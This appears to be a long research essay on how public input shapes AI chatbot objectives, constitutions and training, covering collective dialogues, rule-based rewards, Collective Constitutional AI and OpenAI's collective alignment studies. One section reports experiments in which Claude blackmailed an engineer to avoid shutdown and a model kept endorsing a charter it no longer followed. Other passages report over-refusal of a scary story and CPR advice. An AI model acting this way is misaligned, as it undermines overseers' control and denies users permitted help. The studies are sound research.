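| Trust medical societies most and doctors' opinions least | 64% | – | 73% |

About 1,000 people voted each time, so chance can't explain an 18-point gap between two versions of the same housekeeping clause. Perhaps the organisers changed the answer options or the layout between votes. Whatever the reason, a clause that got 76% in the medical vote might have got around 90% in one of the others.

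Comparing whole policies with whole sets of objectives is fairer, but it still leaves a gap of 15 to 23 points, with 75 to 81% support for the policies and 96 to 98% for the sets of objectives. The answer options may explain part of this gap. In the vote on the whole medical policy, about 13% of people answered "unsure" and about 12% said no. Without the unsure voters, support would have been 86%. Konya and colleagues don't list the answer options for 2024, but if people had to choose between yes and no, that alone could account for several points. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites survey research in which adding an "I don't know" option changed the results dramatically, because many people answer questions on which they have no opinion.

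Two other explanations look weak. The 2024 sample included fewer people who worry about AI, a group less likely to support the 2023 medical policy, but giving the 2023 sample the same mix of attitudes raises support for that policy by only one or two points. Asking people to vote on the parts before the final vote on the whole may have raised support, but both studies did that.

There is some evidence for Konya and colleagues' explanation. One of the least popular clauses in the medical policy, with 65% support, was that the assistant should give approved instructions for treatment such as CPR in an emergency. Presumably nearly everyone wants the patient to live, so many of those who withheld support may have doubted that a chatbot's instructions would help. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which analyses hundreds of expert conversations about AI risk, finds that opposing sides mostly disagree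 about forecasts and about what causes what, and rarely about current facts. The exception is the debate about AI companions, where experts also disagree about definitions and values. This is some evidence against the explanation, because a chatbot that comforts people in distress is much closer to an AI companion than to most other subjects in AI risk.

Some rules in the 2023 policies also won very high support even though they mix wants with predictions. The rule to always suggest a medical professional had 94% support, as did the rule to protect the privacy of people caught up in a war. The 2024 objectives contain predictions too. One is for the user to feel validated and reassured, "leading to increased confidence and hopefulness", which is a claim about cause and effect.

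### Are the objectives too general to oppose?

A simpler explanation is that hardly anyone would vote against these objectives, because few people would want users to develop harmful stereotypes or a mistaken idea of mental health. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a study of public opinion in Germany and the United States, predicts broad support for adjusting AI output for accuracy or safety, and less for contested aims such as correcting bias. Most of the mental-health objectives in the table are about accuracy or safety.

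People who agree on principles can disagree when they apply them. Prothro and Grigg (1960), in *Fundamental Principles of Democracy*, interviewed random samples of registered voters in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and Tallahassee, Florida. Between 94.7 and 98.0% agreed with principles such as "Every citizen should have an equal chance to influence government policy", but agreement stayed below 90% on all ten specific applications they tested. Most voters in both cities wanted to let only taxpayers vote in a referendum on a tax-funded project. In Tallahassee, 42% said that a Black person should not be allowed to run for mayor.

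The range for the general principles is close to the 96 to 98% support for the mental-health objectives. Different predictions may explain some of the later disagreement, since a voter might have expected a Communist mayor to do harm. But whether people who pay no tax should have a vote is largely a question of values. People who almost all support a principle can therefore still disagree about values as well as predictions.

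In their paper on the peacebuilding project, Konya and colleagues acknowledge that bridging may be biased towards "anodyne or abstract statements", because people from different sides agree on these more easily. They call for automatic ways to measure how concrete a statement is.

Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, have since developed a related measure, and their results point the other way. Konya is one of the authors. They treat a policy as ambiguous if people disagree about what it permits. Raters look at a series of cases, and say for each one whether the policy permits it and whether the policy prohibits it. If *x̄* is the average judgement that the policy permits a case, from 0 to 1, the disagreement on that case is

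$$d=4\,\bar{x}\,(1-\bar{x})$$

and the policy's ambiguity is the average of *d* over all the cases. Suppose the objective is that the user takes "appropriate positive action", and the case is a chatbot urging a user to phone an estranged parent. If raters split evenly, *d* is 1. If nine tenths of them think the objective permits this, *d* is 0.36.

Dong and colleagues expected ambiguous statements to win more support across groups, because each side could read them in its own way. But they found no significant relationship between ambiguity and cross-group support in four Polis conversations, one about Uber in Taiwan and three about climate policy in Austria. They also examined statements from the Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts common ground for small groups, in an experiment on British political questions. Participants were less likely to agree strongly with the more ambiguous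 statements, and more likely to agree slightly or stay neutral. The share who disagreed changed little.

This is a reason not to assume that vagueness wins votes, but it doesn't settle the question for the mental-health objectives. The ratings came from language models, and in the one comparison with human raters, on 20 university speech policies, the two sets of scores correlated only moderately (0.48). The results are also correlational, and confused or extreme statements may be both ambiguous and unpopular. A statement can also be hard to oppose without being ambiguous. For example, everyone may agree on what it means for a user to stay safe but disagree about how much privacy to give up for it. The Habermas Machine result suggests that a vote could overstate agreement, because a plain count of supporters treats slight and strong agreement alike and so can miss a loss of enthusiasm.

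General objectives can still be useful. A company that adopted them could not openly tune a chatbot to keep distressed users talking for as long as possible. But because "appropriate" is vague, someone else must still decide whether phoning the parent is a good idea, and 96% public support doesn't help them decide.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Organisers could test both explanations by randomly assigning people to vote on one of four kinds of statement about the same conversations, with the same answer options:

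| | General | Specific |
|---|---|---|
| What happens to the user | The user takes positive steps | The user speaks to a professional within a week |
| What the chatbot does | The chatbot responds helpfully | The chatbot gives a helpline number in its first reply |

If asking about outcomes raises support, the top row should have more support than the bottom row in both columns. If generality raises support, the left column should have more than the right in both rows. Both could be true, and the sizes of the differences would then show which matters more. Each cell would need about a dozen statements, so that one unlucky wording doesn't determine the result, and independent raters should check how general the statements are. About 300 people per cell would be enough to detect a drop in support from 96% to 90%. The total of 1,200 is not many more than voted on each of the 2023 policies.

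The table can't fully isolate predictions, because someone might reject "speaks to a professional within a week" out of doubt that professionals help. A second test would keep the wording fixed and change only the prediction. Everyone would first estimate how often a helpline number leads a user to get help. Half would then see clinicians' estimate of the same rate, and everyone would vote on the rule. If people shared an aim but disagreed about the rule because their predictions differed, those who saw the clinicians' estimate should agree with each other more than those who didn't. More general wording couldn't explain that result, since both halves would vote on the same sentence.

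The ballot should also include statements that force a choice, such as "the user stays safe, even if a relative has to know" and "the user decides who knows, even if that is riskier". Gita and Hugo would vote differently on these. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest testing whether people answer consistently when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't, which would help separate real preferences from answers people make up on the spot.

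As another control, GPT-4 could write a set of mental-health objectives without any public input, and a separate group could vote on it. If that set also got 96%, a high ratification vote would no longer be evidence that the first dialogue had worked, because objectives that merely sound reasonable could win as much support as those that came from the public. The first dialogue might still be worth holding for the concerns it brings up.

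Konya and colleagues write that their process "reliably" produces objectives with this level of support, but they ran it only once in each of three domains, all about mental health. A process that succeeds 37% of the time would succeed three times in a row about 5% of the time, and tests in such similar domains are hardly independent. Repeating the process in one domain with new participants would show whether it produces the same objectives. Running it on AI companions, where even experts disagree about values, would show whether it can still find objectives that nearly everyone supports.

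## How do public objectives change what a model does?

A developer can't tell from an objective such as "the user avoids impulsive actions" what a chatbot should write, however many people support it. Konya and colleagues had experts turn the mental-health objectives into rules and built a score for how well a reply follows them, but they didn't train a model. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a model directly on principles from members of the public, without experts to turn them into rules, but never directly tested whether the model followed the principles.

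### How experts turned objectives into rules

The experts explained why particular replies served or failed the objectives, and GPT-4 drafted rules from their explanations. They also rated some replies to get used to the material, and then proposed rules of their own. With their help, the researchers merged and shortened the candidates until each domain had between 9 and 27 rules. The limit was practical, since experts had to evaluate every rule by hand. Some of the results were:

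| Objective | A rule that experts linked closely to it |
|---|---|
| The user understands the issue or diagnosis better | Try to cite vetted studies or websites |
| The user does *not* get a clinically inaccurate idea of mental health | Never say that a recommendation "will" improve symptoms |
| The user feels validated and reassured | Try to highlight the user's strengths and positive actions |
| The user takes appropriate positive action | Give enough detail for the user to act on a recommendation immediately |

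Several experts then judged whether each rule would help, hurt or make no difference to each objective in its domain. The alignment between rule *r* and objective *j* is

$$\phi_{rj}=i_{rj}-d_{rj}$$

where *i* is the share of experts who expect the rule to make the objective more likely, and *d* is the share who expect it to make the objective less likely. A rule's weight is its average alignment with all the objectives in its domain.

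Suppose five experts judge the rule "always acknowledge the user's distress first" against three objectives. All five think it helps compassion, which gives a score of +1. Two think it helps the user avoid impulsive actions and one thinks it hurts, which gives +0.2. One thinks it helps the user take positive action and one thinks it hurts, which gives 0. The rule's weight is the average of these scores, 0.4. In the study, weights ranged from 0.13 to 0.65 and averaged 0.35, so the experts expected every rule to do more good than harm overall.

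These weights depend on how many experts expect a rule to help, but not on how much they expect it to help. In the mathematics behind the method, φ should be the change in an objective's probability when a reply follows the rule. But a rule that every expert expects to help slightly gets the same +1 as one that every expert expects to help a lot. Averaging across objectives also favours rules that help many of them. If a domain has 17 objectives, and all the experts think a rule is vital to one and irrelevant to the rest, its weight is 1/17, or about 0.06.

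### How the score works

A grader model, GPT-4o, judges how well a reply follows each applicable rule on a five-point scale from 1 ("follows") to −1 ("breaks"). The rule-based reward is the weighted average of these grades:

$$\text{RBR}(x,y)=\frac{\sum_{r\in R(x)}\phi(\{x,y\},r)\;\phi(r,J(x))}{\sum_{r\in R(x)}\phi(r,J(x))}$$

Here *x* is the user's message and *y* is the reply. *R*(*x*) and *J*(*x*) are the rules and objectives for that kind of message, φ({*x*,*y*},*r*) is the grade for rule *r*, and φ(*r*,*J*(*x*)) is the rule's weight.

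Take a reply to the distressed user from the first section, who is about to quit a job and leave a partner. The reply gives a calming exercise in full, acknowledges the distress only in passing, and tells the user to break up. The weights and grades are invented:

| Rule | Grade | Weight | Grade × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give enough detail to act on immediately | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Acknowledge the user's distress first | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
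| Avoid unsolicited advice on personal decisions | −1 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Total | | 1.2 | 0.6 |

The score is 0.6 / 1.2 = 0.5, well into the positive half of the scale, even though the reply urged the kind of impulsive act that the public wanted to avoid. A developer who blocked only replies with negative scores would let this one through. Averaging is a reasonable way to compare decent replies, but it can't enforce a rule that no reply should break.

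The formula also treats each rule's effect as independent of the others, a limit Konya and colleagues acknowledge. For example, detailed instructions may help a user who feels heard but annoy one who doesn't, and a sum of separate grades can't represent that.

### What the test on 65 replies found

To check the score, mental-health experts rated how well each of 65 replies served the objectives. The correlation between the average rating for each reply and its score was 0.841, where 1 means the two rise and fall exactly together and 0 means no such relationship. Given the small sample, the true figure is probably between 0.75 and 0.90.

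The researchers also measured how well the score separates good replies from bad ones, using a statistic called AUC. An AUC of 0.964 means that, about 96% of the time, a randomly chosen reply that the experts judged good on balance has a higher score than a randomly chosen reply that they judged bad. If scores were assigned at random, the figure would be 50%.

This is a strong result for such a simple formula, but experts chose the rules based on what they thought would help users, and experts also judged which replies would help users. No distressed person read the replies, so the test can't show that people act less impulsively when a chatbot scores well. Konya and colleagues also don't say whether the 65 replies were separate from the ones that experts discussed while writing the rules, and any overlap would inflate the score.

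When the researchers gave every rule the same weight, the correlation was 0.833, which was not statistically different from 0.841. Equal weights were unlikely to change much, since every rule already had a positive weight. But the objectives enter the formula only through the weights. The same experts might have written equally good rules from their general training, without seeing what the public wanted, and Konya and colleagues had no such list to compare with.

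They did test whether experts' first impressions of a rule predicted its usefulness, meaning how well its grades tracked the experts' verdicts on replies. Before judging a rule against the objectives, experts said whether they personally supported it. This support didn't predict usefulness, with a correlation that averaged −0.17 across the three domains. Alignment with the objectives did slightly better, at 0.23, and so did a rating of the rule's importance that experts gave afterwards, at 0.29. With at most 27 rules in a domain, nearly all of these figures could be due to chance, but they are at least a reason not to pick rules by asking experts which ones they like.

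Konya and colleagues did not train a model on the score. Training would be a harder test, because it pushes a model towards whatever raises the score, which may include replies that the grader rates highly but that don't help the user.

### Training a model on the public's own principles

Huang and colleagues ran their experiment, Collective Constitutional AI, in 2023 and published it in 2024. They recruited 1,002 American adults, a sample representative by age, gender, income and region, and screened out people who had not read about or discussed generative AI. Participants used a version of Polis to vote on statements about how a chatbot should behave, and could add their own after 30 votes. The team supplied 21 initial statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

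The team turned these statements into a constitution in four steps.

1. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements.
2. The team ranked these by group-aware consensus and kept those that scored at least 0.723.
3. Three people merged similar statements, first separately and then by agreement.
4. The team reworded each result as an instruction for comparing two replies. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

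The team chose the agreement cut-off of 0.723 to control the length of the public constitution. Anthropic's constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so they went down the ranking until they had 95 too, because they thought training was more likely to work on a document of similar size. If Anthropic's constitution had contained fewer ideas, an idea would have needed more agreement to be included in the public one.

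Huang and colleagues then trained two models, one with the 75 public principles and the other with a "standard" constitution, the 58 principles that Anthropic had published for Claude. Everything else was the same, including the pretraining data, the human ratings for helpfulness, the training prompts and the random seeds. This is a well-controlled comparison between the two documents, but it doesn't isolate the effect of public input, because the documents also differ in style. The standard constitution is repetitive (the word "harmless" appears six times), while the team removed repetition from the public one.

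The public and standard constitutions shared roughly half of their concepts. The public constitution put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities. It also mostly described behaviour to encourage, while the standard one focused more on behaviour to avoid.

| Measure | Public model | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge test (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
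| School mathematics test (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, rated by people | 6 ± 9.1 | 8 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, rated by people | 0 ± 8.9 | 22 ± 8.9 |

The last two rows use Elo scores, a system from chess that turns wins and losses into points. The models were equally able and about equally helpful. On harmlessness the standard model came out ahead, by a margin that was only just statistically significant. A lead of 22 points means that raters would prefer it about 53% of the time, so most users would never notice. (The paper's table labels this row "Harmfulness", which would reverse the result, but its text treats the scores as harmlessness.)

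The clearest gain was on BBQ, a test of social bias, where the public model was less biased on all nine dimensions, with a comparatively large improvement on disability. In this test, the model gets questions without enough information to answer them. For example, it might read a story that mentions a young man and an old man, and then have to say which was forgetful. A biased model picks the old man, but the right answer is that nobody can tell.

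Caution may explain part of this gain. On a separate set of opinion-poll questions, the public model declined to give an opinion more often than the standard model did, and a model that readily withholds judgement will do well on a test where doing so is correct. Declining to answer also made its answers 2 to 3 percentage points less like those of Americans in every political group. Public input can have this effect because people can hold strong opinions and still want a chatbot to keep out of politics.

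On questions of fact, the public model was often less reserved. Asked whether the moon landing was faked, it answered no and explained the evidence, while the standard model replied that it had no view on such controversial claims. The public model also said that dogfighting should be banned, which the standard model would not discuss. Two of the researchers wrote these prompts to bring out differences between the constitutions, so the examples show that the models could differ but not how often.

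Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of adherence. As the closest substitute, they told the models about principles from the public constitution and asked for their reaction. The public model tended to agree with the principles, while the standard model tended not to. Later experiments show that such agreement may reveal little about a model's behaviour.

### How developers train on written principles now

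Short lists of "choose the response that" principles come from an earlier stage of the field. Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) contrasts the explicit principles of Claude's earlier constitution with the situational judgement that the new one is meant to develop. The new document, Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), weighs clear rules against cultivating good judgement and sound values. Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, put its length at about 20,000 words and discuss its use in several stages of training.

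Scoring replies against a list, which developers call a rubric, has meanwhile become an ordinary training method. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes essentially the same rule-based reward as that of Konya and colleagues, but without public input. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the method, describes how rubrics extend reinforcement learning to tasks that have no checkable right answer. OpenAI has since had members of the public write rubrics.

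Developers also try to teach a model the reasons behind its principles. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic with fictional dilemmas, such as one in which Claude could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training on thousands of examples of the model behaving well in similar dilemmas reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the model's reasoning about its ethics and values, misconduct fell to about 3%.

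A different kind of example, in which a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave advice, worked just as well with far less text. Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it while consulting the relevant part of the constitution. Without the rewriting step, the misconduct rate was 19%. Anthropic's researchers also cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% by training a model on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs. In a separate experiment, the benefits of training on constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

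If this holds for public objectives, a developer would want to know why people chose them. Participants in a collective dialogue often give reasons, but the condensed objectives mostly leave them out. A model can learn less from "The user avoids impulsive actions" alone than from the same sentence with a dozen participants' accounts of impulsive decisions they regretted.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) got much less encouraging results in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They trained models on documents about a fictional charter for assigning trading ships to routes, and then on examples of the task in which following the charter and maximising profit always led to the same choice. When the researchers made the two conflict, the main model followed the charter 90% of the time, so the documents had shaped its behaviour.

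The researchers repeated the experiment after replacing 164 of the 8,192 task examples (2%) with ones that favoured profit over the charter. The rate at which the model followed the charter fell from 90% to 13%. In conversation, however, it could reproduce the charter as well as before, and its stated preference was still for following rules over making a profit. This is a serious problem for any test that relies on a model's stated agreement with its principles, including the one by Huang and colleagues.

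Another of their experiments tested whether a model applies rules that it reads about but never practises. The charter had seven clauses, but the task examples demonstrated only five. The main model applied the other two clauses 53% of the time after reading about them, compared with 19% for a model that had not read about them. For a smaller model, the figures were 37% and 26%. This carry-over matters because developers can't demonstrate every situation that a public objective covers.

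The two sets of findings can be reconciled. Anthropic's documents seem to have worked where the rest of the training gave little guidance, while those of Baines and colleagues failed when other training examples encouraged the opposite. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its rewards encouraged cheating, and Baines and colleagues warn that their set-up may not match what leading companies do. A company that trained a chatbot on the public's objectives and also rewarded it for keeping people talking might therefore get a chatbot that endorses the objectives but still keeps people talking.

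### Do models follow their principles?

Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *C3AI*, ran the kind of test that was missing from Huang and colleagues' study. They fine-tuned a small open model on Anthropic's 58 principles and had it answer 300 users' messages. For each principle, a second model compared these answers with the untuned model's. The tuned model won 45.5% of the comparisons on average, when it should have won clearly more than half if the training had worked.

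The tuned model did well on avoiding aggression (63%) and on caution with medical advice (62%), but badly on friendliness (26%) and on putting humanity first (25%). Kyrychenko and colleagues conclude that models learn specific, negatively worded principles more easily than positive, abstract ones. That would be a problem for the public constitution, since more than half of its principles encourage a behavior. But the pattern has exceptions, and the lowest score (23%) was for a negatively worded principle about ethical sensitivity. The judge, a small model, was also weak, agreeing with people only 67% of the time when the researchers asked it to pick the more helpful of two replies.

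Large commercial models do much better. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) audited 16 models from six developers. For three companies with published rules, they had the company's model answer test questions and then judge its own answers. They argue that a model should at least satisfy its maker's rules in its own judgement. The newer audit *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* split Anthropic's constitution into 205 testable statements and used an AI agent to try to provoke violations over several turns of conversation. OpenAI runs its own tests against the Model Spec.

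| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Ahmed and colleagues, own rules and own judge | Anthropic 82%, OpenAI 76%, Google 64% followed |
| OpenAI, Model Spec | 72% followed by GPT-4o, 89% by GPT-5 Thinking, 87% by GPT-5.4 Thinking |
| *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?*, Anthropic's constitution | violations down from 15.0% (Claude Sonnet 4) to 2.0% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) |

The three rows aren't comparable with each other. Ahmed and colleagues, for example, picked questions to produce both good and bad answers, so their percentages don't describe ordinary use. The improvement within each company's models is more informative, and it is large. Some failures will still escape such tests. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* points out that a user may not notice being manipulated, and that tight deadlines can make a company's evaluations worse.

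All these audits tested adherence to rules that companies wrote for themselves. The results suggest that a leading model would now follow a public constitution fairly closely if its developer trained it to, which was much less certain in 2023. But better adherence is useful only if the constitution still reflects what the public meant.

### Where the public's meaning gets lost

Some of what the public means is lost during moderation. Huang and colleagues removed "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because their chatbot had no means of reporting anything. This was sensible in 2023, but models now work as agents that can send email, and whether an AI should ever report its user is one of the more important questions to ask the public. A list of removed statements, with the reason for each removal, would let later organisers restore such statements.

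Merging statements loses more of their content. One participant's statement began "The AI should show concern for all but not try to inject its opinion", and went on to ask for facts. The team merged it with a similar statement into "The AI should stick with facts over opinion", which dropped the concern for all. Merging also changes emphasis. The team reduced ten statements about objectivity to four so that repeated ideas wouldn't get extra weight just because participants hadn't seen each other's versions. That is fair, but repetition can also be a sign that many people care about something.

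The principle "Choose the response that is least scary" presumably began as a wish for an AI that doesn't frighten people. Reworded as a comparison between two replies, it always favors the less scary one, even when both are already mild enough or the user wants to be scared. When the researchers asked the public model for "a very scary story about death", it declined, while the standard model wrote one.

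Kyrychenko and colleagues had a language model do similar rewording and judged that 88.5% of the results needed no correction. But they checked whether each new sentence matched the old one, so "least scary" would probably have passed. A participant who saw the model refuse the story might have objected at once.

A principle can also require something that training on text can't provide. Participants wanted an AI that learns from its mistakes. When asked whether it could learn new things, the public model replied "Absolutely!" and said it was designed to learn continuously. The standard model replied that it did not improve over time. Training had rewarded replies that *indicate* learning, so the public model claimed to learn, even though the same constitution calls for honesty in several places. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) lists feasibility among its criteria for a good constitution, meaning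 that the AI can act on each principle, and the principle about learning should have failed that criterion.

That paper's criteria also include coherence, meaning that the principles don't contradict each other. Under the public constitution, the model should prefer the reply most likely to go along with the conversation "without filter", and also the reply that least encourages unlawful acts. Huang and colleagues left the model to resolve such conflicts. Participants had approved each principle separately, so nobody knows which they would have put first.

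Expert rules avoid some of these problems because they describe behaviour precisely, but they can miss the objective in other ways. Suppose the chatbot tells the distressed user to sleep on it before resigning. A grader that reads the experts' rule literally would mark this down as unsolicited advice on a personal decision, even though it does more to prevent an impulsive act than saying nothing would.

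Ahmed and colleagues found that judging models marked replies explaining how to perform CPR as violations of OpenAI's rules. The rules at the time required the assistant to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to give only generic advice, with a disclaimer about its lack of expertise. Ahmed and colleagues blame the wording of the rule and the judges' narrow reading of it. If a developer had used those verdicts as rewards, training would have taught the model to withhold instructions that could save a life. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* concludes that training is robust to erroneous rewards, but a misreading that recurs every time the rule applies won't cancel out over many replies, as random mistakes partly should.

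Neither project took its finished product back to the public. Participants in the mental-health study never voted on the rules, and those in Collective Constitutional AI voted on the original statements but not on the merged and reworded principles. Huang and colleagues suggest showing participants examples of model behaviour and having them judge particular cases. Caputo gives a reason to think this would help: a legal rule's meaning becomes clearer as judges apply it to varied cases. A few hundred public verdicts on replies like the refused story or the CPR instructions would show a developer what the words were supposed to mean, and would probably cost less than another round of drafting.

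Disagreement needs a different remedy, because cases can't reveal a shared meaning that doesn't exist. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes marking every provision of a constitution as settled, contested or underdetermined. A contested provision has a primary version and one or more minority versions of equal standing, each with a record of who proposed it and why. A disagreement qualifies only if it persists after informed discussion, reflects the views of a group rather than just individuals, and concerns values rather than facts. An underdetermined provision deliberately leaves the matter open until someone knows where the model will operate, for example because countries' laws conflict. The same people would draft all the versions of a contested provision, so that poor drafting doesn't put any side at a disadvantage.

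Whether a chatbot should ever alert a relative seems a good candidate for contested status. The constitution could include one version that protects the user's privacy and another that allows an alert in an emergency. Beltoft and colleagues let developers decide what the model then does. The model could describe both positions, follow the primary version by default and a minority version in some settings, or hand the decision to a person. In many products, it would presumably follow the primary version. Beltoft and colleagues simulated how well such a constitution would withstand ill-intentioned contributors, but did not train a model on one.

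## Who decides whether public input takes effect?

Participants in the chatbot projects described so far could not require a company to use what they had agreed on. A company can accept, reword, postpone or drop an objective. OpenAI's collective alignment work shows how a company makes these decisions, because OpenAI reported what a sample of the public wanted, which proposals it adopted, and some of its reasons for rejecting the rest.

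### What OpenAI asked in 2025

OpenAI ran pilot studies with around 1,000 people before it released a new Model Spec in February 2025. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) attributes some of the changes to these pilots but doesn't specify which ones.

For the study it published that August, OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries. Each saw between 5 and 20 invented messages to a chatbot, chosen because people may reasonably disagree about the best reply. One was a question about whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. For every message, the participant ranked four replies, explained the ranking, and scored a list of things a good reply might do or avoid. Participants didn't read the Model Spec.

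OpenAI built a Model Spec Ranker, a reasoning model instructed to rank the same replies by applying the Model Spec. When GPT-5 Thinking did the ranking, participants agreed with it about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on fairness, objectivity and admitting uncertainty. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

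The 80% is based on one model's interpretation of the Spec, which can be read in many ways. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranker's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced its rankings. Such training tends to make a model agree with people whatever document it is applying. Having GPT-5 Thinking rank the replies again without the Spec would help test this. If it still agreed with participants 78% of the time, the Spec would explain little of the agreement.

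Participants also didn't read or vote on each other's answers, so this was a survey of individual preferences and not a collective dialogue. OpenAI focused on preferences that the crowd shared, but it didn't use bridging-based ranking to find them.

### From rankings to proposed changes

OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into new wording for the Spec. In the automated version, a reasoning model studied the cases where participants and the ranker differed, and proposed changes. The ranker then applied each changed Spec, and the software kept the changes that brought the ranker's rankings closer to the participants'. In the other version, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a reasoning model judged whether participants' written explanations supported each change, contradicted it or didn't address it.

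The researcher noticed things that the software missed. For example, the researcher inferred from one conversation that participants would want the model to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent. But a researcher can't read hundreds of thousands of rankings. The automated version is also limited because its proposals depend on the ranker's interpretation of the Spec, so a different model could have produced different ones.

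Participants did not vote on the proposed wording in either version. OpenAI's participants expressed preferences about particular replies, and staff inferred the general rules. OpenAI concedes that its interpretation may not match what participants meant, and that the only way to be sure would be to ask them about each change and its effects on the model. The mental-health study did put its objectives to a second sample.

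### Three proposals and what happened to them

OpenAI staff then reviewed the proposals internally, weighing them against safety policy, product changes already under way, and risks the survey couldn't measure. OpenAI distinguishes clarifications, where participants want something it already intended but worded badly in the Spec, from changes of principle. OpenAI also says a change is less likely to be adopted if it affects a higher-authority rule.

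OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the study, sets out three of the decisions:

| What participants favoured | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Political content for a broad audience, whichever politician, party or campaign it concerns | adopted | clarifies what the Spec allows |
| More political content tailored to particular audiences | not adopted | risk of individualised political targeting on a large scale |
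| Erotica for consenting adults | deferred | needs more research and safeguards |

The old text already allowed "general persuasive political content" that didn't exploit the characteristics of an individual or group. The new text replaced "general" with content for "an unspecified or broad audience" and added that the topic makes no difference. That probably settled some confusion about whether a user could ask for a speech attacking a named senator, but it didn't require OpenAI to give up anything it had wanted to keep. The public and OpenAI did disagree about tailored content, and OpenAI's view prevailed. Its rules on political campaigning prohibit individualised or segmented campaign messages for distribution, even if a human checks them first.

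In its account of the study, LLMBase counts the third decision, the deferral, as one of two participant preferences that OpenAI declined to implement. Because the deferral had no date, it is hard for participants to tell it from a refusal. Then in October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that erotica was coming to ChatGPT. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, the announcement surprised his staff. Altman wrote that OpenAI was not "the elected moral police of the world", and suggested that erotic content would increase growth and revenue.

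In January 2026, OpenAI's advisory board on wellbeing unanimously opposed the plan. Its members feared users would become emotionally dependent and minors would get around the age checks. OpenAI had already told the board that it intended to go ahead. Its age-detection system had at times mistaken about 12% of minors for adults. With around 100 million users under 18 each week, that error rate would misclassify about 12 million of them. OpenAI postponed the launch in early March. Blaze Media's *Sexting with chatbots is too far, OpenAI decides* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI then shelved the plan indefinitely, after staff and investors raised concerns and the likely gains came to look small.

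The survey seems to have had little influence. Participants supported something OpenAI had already said it intended to allow, and OpenAI went ahead with the plan, then postponed it for other reasons. The advisory board couldn't stop the plan. Postponing it was probably the right decision, given the age-detection figures, but it shows that neither kind of advice counted for much until it matched the company's own concerns.

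### CoVal: recording why people prefer a reply

A ranking shows which reply a person preferred, but not why. In January 2026, OpenAI released a dataset that uses another part of the same survey to record those reasons. In *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), participants rated six ready-made criteria for each message from −10 ("avoid this") to +10 ("do this"), and could add their own. After the team removed unusable material, 986 messages and about 15,000 criteria remained.

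CoVal comes in two versions. The full version keeps all the usable criteria, about 15 per message, including those that contradict each other. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is to avoid religious commentary unless the user asks for it, and another is to include relevant Islamic context. The core version keeps at most four criteria per message. Language models and human reviewers merged duplicates and picked the highest-rated criteria they judged compatible.

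To score a reply *y* on the full version, a grader model checks which criteria it satisfies, and the software computes

$$\text{score}(y)=\frac{\sum_k s_k(y)\,\bar r_k\,n_k^{1/4}}{\text{highest achievable total}}$$

where *s*ₖ is 1 if the reply satisfies criterion *k* and 0 if it doesn't, *r̄*ₖ is the criterion's average rating, and *n*ₖ is the number of people who rated it. The score on the core version is simply the share of criteria that the reply satisfies.

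The fourth root gives widely rated criteria more weight, but not much more. A criterion that 16 people rate +6 on average contributes 6 × 2 = 12. Participants didn't see each other's additions, so only the author of an added criterion rated it. If that author gave it +10, it contributes 10, nearly as much as the criterion that 16 people rated.

The average also hides opposition that a bridging score would reveal. If twelve people rate a criterion +10 and four rate it −6, the average is +6, the same as if all sixteen had rated it +6. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects the dominant views in the sample. In one of its messages, a parent wants help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. The core criteria ask the model to avoid expressing personal opinions and to affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual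 ones. Many people would agree with both, but a parent with traditional religious beliefs is unlikely to consider the second one neutral.

To test the scores, Hitzig and colleagues recruited 982 people, 685 of whom had taken part before. They used 140 of the messages and three replies to each: the crowd's earlier favourite, a version rewritten to satisfy more of the criteria, and a version rewritten only to be clearer and more helpful. When two replies had different scores, individuals preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The scores predicted the crowd's overall order better, matching it on 75% of pairs with the full criteria and 76% with the core ones. Guessing would be right 50% of the time on either test.

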